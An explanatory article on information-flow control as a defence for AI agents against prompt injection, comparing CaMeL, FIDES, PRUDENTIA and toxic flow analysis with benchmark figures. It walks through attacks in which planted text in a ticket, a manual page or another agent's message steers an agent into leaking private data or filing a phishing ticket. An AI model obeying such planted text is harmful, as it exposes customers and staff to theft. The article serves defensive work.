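Information-flow control labels data by its origin and permitted readers, and software outside the model checks the labels before each tool call. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the underlying mathematics in 1976.

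### Two labels and two checks

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) proposes labelling each piece of data with a trust level and a set of permitted readers. In the simplest version, data is untrusted if an attacker could have written it, and trusted otherwise.

When the agent combines data, the result takes the lowest trust level of its sources, and only people who may read every source may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent answering Alex's email. Alex and Priya may read a message with sales figures, and Alex and Marco may read a message asking about them. Only Alex may read a reply that draws on both, because {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

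Nobody can reliably tell which passages in a model's context influenced a given sentence, so the cautious solution is to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. A secret then keeps its label even when the model paraphrases it, whereas the guard in the MCPHunt study looked for an exact copy.

Before each call, the software makes two checks:

1. **Trust:** the data that led the model to choose the call, and the data in its arguments, must be trusted enough for that tool. A search may need no trust at all, while creating a ticket may need a lot.
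2. **Readers:** everyone who can read the destination must be a permitted reader of the data.

Neither check requires the model to recognise an attack.

### The help desk with numbers

Suppose 12 people at the company with three connections are allowed to read the customer rows. The company's own software writes those rows, so they are trusted. An outside reporter has filed a ticket that 400 staff can read, including those 12. Counting the reporter, the ticket has 401 readers, and its text is untrusted.

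A summary of both the rows and the ticket is untrusted, and only the 12 staff may read it. The company lets the agent run read-only queries based on any data, trusted or not, but anything that writes to Jira must be based on trusted data. An engineer who is one of the 12 starts the agent.

| Call | What led to it | Who could read the destination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post a standard acknowledgement on the reporter's ticket | The engineer's request | 401 people, all permitted | Passes |
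| Put a summary of the rows in a restricted ticket | The engineer's request | 8 of the 12 | Passes |
| Put the same summary in an internal comment on the reporter's ticket | The engineer's request | 400 staff, 388 of them not permitted | Blocked by the reader check |
| Query the database for another customer's rows | An instruction in the ticket | Only the engineer, through the agent | Passes, and the rows keep their 12 readers |
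| Post those rows as a reply to the reporter | An instruction in the ticket | 401 people, 389 of them not permitted | Blocked by both checks |
| Create a bug ticket that quotes the reporter | An instruction in the ticket | 400 staff, all permitted | Blocked by the trust check |
| Search the manual for a phrase that includes a customer's record | The engineer's request | The outside firm, whose staff are not permitted | Blocked by the reader check |

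Labels would stop an attack like Cato's, in which one server supplies both the hostile text and the private data. The query for another customer's rows still goes through, but the reply that would leak them is blocked. Labels also block leaks through the documentation search, which no permission setting could fully prevent. An image or link that points to an unapproved website can count as a destination that anyone may read.

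Labels on individual rows would also help when an outside service swaps one customer's account number for another's and the agent fetches the wrong invoice. The invoice's permitted readers are the support staff and the customer it belongs to, so the reader check would stop the agent from sending it to anyone else.

This simple version blocks a lot of legitimate work. Once the agent has read the ticket, everything it writes counts as untrusted, so it cannot file a bug even if the engineer asks it to. Costa and colleagues tested such an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. With OpenAI's o1 model, it completed 17.1% of the Slack tasks, compared with 87.6% without the checks. Later designs therefore try to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls.

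### CaMeL: the plan comes first

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the model commit to a plan before the agent reads anything from outside. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program that contains every tool call the task may need.
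2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the tools' results in variables, and the planning model never sees their contents.
3. If the task involves understanding a text, such as summarising a ticket, the program passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter tracks which sources each value came from and checks the company's policies before each tool call.

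An instruction in a ticket can corrupt the quarantined model's summary, but it can't add a database query to the program. If the program says "if the customer reports a failed export, look up their account", the ticket's author can influence whether that lookup happens, but can only choose among paths that the planning model wrote in advance.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results that CaMeL's designers reported for OpenAI's o3. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind it was built to stop succeeded, but it used about 2.8 times as much text. In *AutoDojo* (2026), task completion fell further with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, from 77.2% without CaMeL to 52.6% with it. The success rate of a fixed set of attacks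 fell from 6.9% to 1.8%.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on teams of agents without reader policies, so their results measure only the effect of fixing the plan. On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test with 949 attacks per model, it reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

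Most of that improvement came from older models. Without a defence, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Fable 5 let through 1.5%. A company with a current model would therefore use CaMeL mainly to guard against attacks the benchmark does not contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as proof of general immunity, since other researchers have found attacks that work on every leading model they tested.

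The remaining 0.2% came from text passing between agents. In a demonstration of this weakness, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetches the records, which contain a planted instruction. The coordinator then includes the summary in its request to a second agent, which sends messages. That agent's planning model treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it plans an extra email that sends the applicants' data to the attacker.

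All three agents ran CaMeL correctly. The untrusted label disappeared when one agent's data became another agent's instructions, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. They fixed it by sending the data separately from the request, in variables the second planning model can't read. With this fix, no attacks succeeded, and scores on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average. A company that splits its help-desk agent into one agent per server needs a similar separation if the agents pass text automatically.

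### FIDES: labels at run time

Some tasks can't be planned in advance because the next step depends on what the agent finds. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes and updates the labels after every step.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. It can also have a quarantined model examine the contents, or read them itself. If it reads them itself, its context becomes untrusted, and the trust check then blocks many later tool calls.

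FIDES can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. If the planning model only needs to check whether an email contains a meeting request, it can restrict the answer to yes or no. The email's author can make that answer wrong, but can't fit an instruction into it. A company can decide that this little untrusted data is safe enough to influence a consequential call.

In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, by the researchers' own count. FIDES allowed 21 with its checks switched off and none with them on, so hiding text was not enough by itself. The table gives the share of tasks completed with o1, when there was no attack:

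| Tasks | No checks | Simple labels | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

The losses are largest in banking and Slack, where over 40% of the tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do. Several banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the trust check is meant to stop. Help-desk work has the same problem, because tickets are requests from strangers. FIDES did better with o1 than with GPT-4o, and both models are now old, so a current model would probably lose fewer tasks.

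Later designs try to reduce this drawback. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each call just before it runs, looking at both the origin of its arguments and what the user's request authorises. It had the lowest attack success rate of the defences compared in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, and it reduced task completion by at most three percentage points. The tested version can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked, which lets more tasks finish but gives up part of the guarantee proved for a stricter version.

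The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists two more. NeuroTaint tracks untrusted influence through the model and the software around it, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources have influenced sensitive arguments.

### Toxic flow analysis: a search before use

Toxic flow analysis looks for risky combinations of tools before an agent uses them. Invariant Labs, by then part of the security company Snyk, released it in July 2025. Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes a graph of all the orders in which an agent might call its tools. The software labels each tool by how far to trust it, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out, then scores the sequences that could cause a leak.

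Snyk's *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) applies the method to Zenity's attack through a Jira ticket. The scanner looks for tools that together supply the lethal trifecta, and it uses AI classifiers to sort them. It would originally have missed the attack because it examined only the MCP servers a user had added, while the file reader and web access were built into Cursor. Snyk then added an option to include built-in tools.

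The scan doesn't reduce the number of tasks the agent completes because it doesn't interfere with the agent while it runs. It is also easy to try, though Snyk's *Agent Scan* warns that scanning a server configuration runs the commands in it, so the user should read them first. Snyk's two articles give no detection rate.

For the company with three connections, the scanner should find a dangerous combination immediately. Its warning is a good reason to remove a tool that nobody needs. But the help desk has to read tickets, look up customer records and post replies, and the warning is the same whether a reply is normal or a theft. The combination Snyk describes also doesn't cover a false ticket, which requires no private data.

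### Labels in commercial products

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its kit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). A developer labels each source of data and states what each tool will accept, and the framework blocks calls that break the rules or asks a person to approve them.

Microsoft also worked with GitHub on an experimental setting in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent. GitHub's MCP server can now label its results, and the agent combines these labels as it works. If the agent has read both an outsider's public issue and a private repository, it can't post to a public page without approval. The setting covers only some tools on GitHub's server and no other MCP servers, so it would not protect an agent connected to Jira.

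The labels use a general-purpose field that MCP already has, and hosts that don't support them can ignore them. For a Microsoft Teams channel, a policy can get the member list from the server and compare it with the message's permitted readers. The same check on Jira would need an up-to-date list of everyone who can open the ticket, including the outside reporter. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't provide them, and says it will work with the MCP community on a common standard.

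### A false ticket that the user asked for

Labels are a better defence against false data than most alternatives. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that, on an undefended agent, planted instructions worked 0.2% of the time and planted data 49.1%. CaMeL's strict mode stopped all of the data attacks, while the other defences tested each let through 22.2% to 50.0%.

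Labels would also stop the false ticket if the engineer had only asked how to use the export function. A CaMeL program for that question searches the manual and returns an answer without calling Jira, so the notice on the page cannot produce a ticket.

But suppose the engineer asks the agent to check the manual for known faults in the export function and file a bug if there is one. With CaMeL, the attack goes like this:

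1. The planning model writes a program that searches the manual, has the quarantined model decide whether the page reports a fault and, if so, puts a summary into a new ticket for the developers.
2. The quarantined model reads the attacker's notice. It answers that there is a fault, and its summary includes the request to sign in at a linked page.
3. The interpreter checks the call. The engineer's request led to it and determined the project, and the manual is public, so all 400 staff may read the text.
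4. Jira creates the ticket.

The description is untrusted, but a policy that allows the engineer's task has to accept it. Costa and colleagues make the same choice for messages. The recipient must come from a trusted source, but the message may contain untrusted text, because an agent could not otherwise send anyone a summary of their email. They state that FIDES does not protect against injections that change only the wording. Narisetty and colleagues, who report that CaMeL's designers also exclude this problem, expect it to grow as people act on more text written by agents.

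In its tests, FIDES used an even looser policy, which let an agent send a Slack message even when untrusted text had led to it, provided that everyone in the channel could read the contents and the message had no untrusted link. If a company used that policy for Jira, the manual page could cause an agent to create a ticket nobody had asked for, as long as the ticket asked staff to post a password in a comment instead of linking to a login page.

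### The reader as a destination

The reader check covers people only as possible recipients of a leak. It confirms that 400 staff are allowed to see the text, but doesn't check whether the text should be able to direct what they do. The support worker who opens the ticket can sign in to systems that the agent can't reach, so if a tool with that much access needs trusted input, the worker does too.

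The ticket therefore needs a trust requirement that depends on what its readers might do, as well as a list of who they are. That leaves the company with four ways to handle text from the manual:

| Option | What the attacker can still do | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the text and record only that the agent found a relevant page | Send a developer to the page | A ticket that explains the fault |
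| Quote it in a box marked as outside text | Persuade a reader who ignores the mark | Little, apart from a tidy summary |
| Remove links | Ask for a password in a comment, or give a false phone number | Links to genuine fixes |
| Use fixed fields | Report a fault that does not exist | Details that fit none of the fields |

Fixed fields restrict the attacker most. Suppose the company writes the ticket's sentences, and the quarantined model can only choose one of 20 versions, one of 50 functions and one of four severity levels. That allows 20 × 50 × 4 = 4,000 tickets, none of which contains a request to sign in. A false report could still waste a developer's morning or lead them to undo a good update.

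For this help desk, fixed fields with a marked quotation underneath seem a sensible default. The fields show the developer where to look, and the quotation preserves the detail. Removing links from the quotation would stop a reader from clicking through to a false login page. Information-flow control makes the quotation easier to mark, because the host already tracks where the text came from.

Jira would also have to store the mark. If it saves the description as ordinary text under the engineer's name, the next agent that reads the ticket may treat the attacker's claims as trusted. This is another case of boundary laundering, through a ticket instead of a message between agents.

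### Effort, blocked work and wrong labels

Labelling is a lot of work. To add a server to Microsoft's gateway, somebody has to define the format of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and choose or write a policy. Atlassian's server has dozens of tools for Jira alone. To reduce this work, Microsoft derives rough labels from the hints that MCP servers already supply, for example by treating results from any tool that contacts the outside world as untrusted. But a hostile server can supply false hints, so the company itself has to set the labels for the documentation server.

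The designers' best reply to the charge of over-blocking is that earlier tests made the wrong comparison. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent without labels completes more tasks only if nobody has to approve its actions. Many real hosts ask for approval. The researchers therefore counted how often a person would have to step in, and built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that takes the policies into account when it plans its actions.

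With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asked before every consequential action. These results are a fair argument for labels at a company that already requires approvals, but are less persuasive for one that has switched on auto-run.

PRUDENTIA saves some approvals by letting the user endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can mark the email as trusted once and let the agent do all ten. This also means that a single mistake can do more harm. If an engineer endorses the false manual page, its text becomes trusted, and even a strict rule on ticket descriptions would then let that text through.

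Wrong labels are the most serious problem, because the software enforces them as reliably as correct ones. If a developer forgets to label a tool's data, Agent Framework treats that data as trusted and public. Microsoft lists this as a limitation and has asked developers whether unlabelled data should be untrusted by default, which would be safer but would block more work. GitHub's server labels files and issues in private repositories as trusted. The same rule would be dangerous for a private Jira site, where anyone who emails the help desk can create a ticket. Narisetty and colleagues add that a user can paste hostile text into a request, and most designs trust requests completely.

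The agent's choices can also leak information, even when every label is right. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES controls the direct movement of data, but someone who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the private data behind those decisions. The researchers consider banning all such leaks too restrictive to be practical.

Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers have tested these designs mostly against attacks written in advance. Filters and specially trained models also did well on such tests, until attackers who knew the defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time. When Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a related defence that checks tool calls against rules but doesn't track where data came from, the attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. This result is only mildly reassuring,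 because they used one small model and a single attack template, and they sell security tools built on the same approach.

CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. The planning model reads the descriptions along with the user's request, so a poisoned description can change the plan. The company still has to inspect and pin the documentation server's tool descriptions, even if it labels every page the server returns as untrusted.
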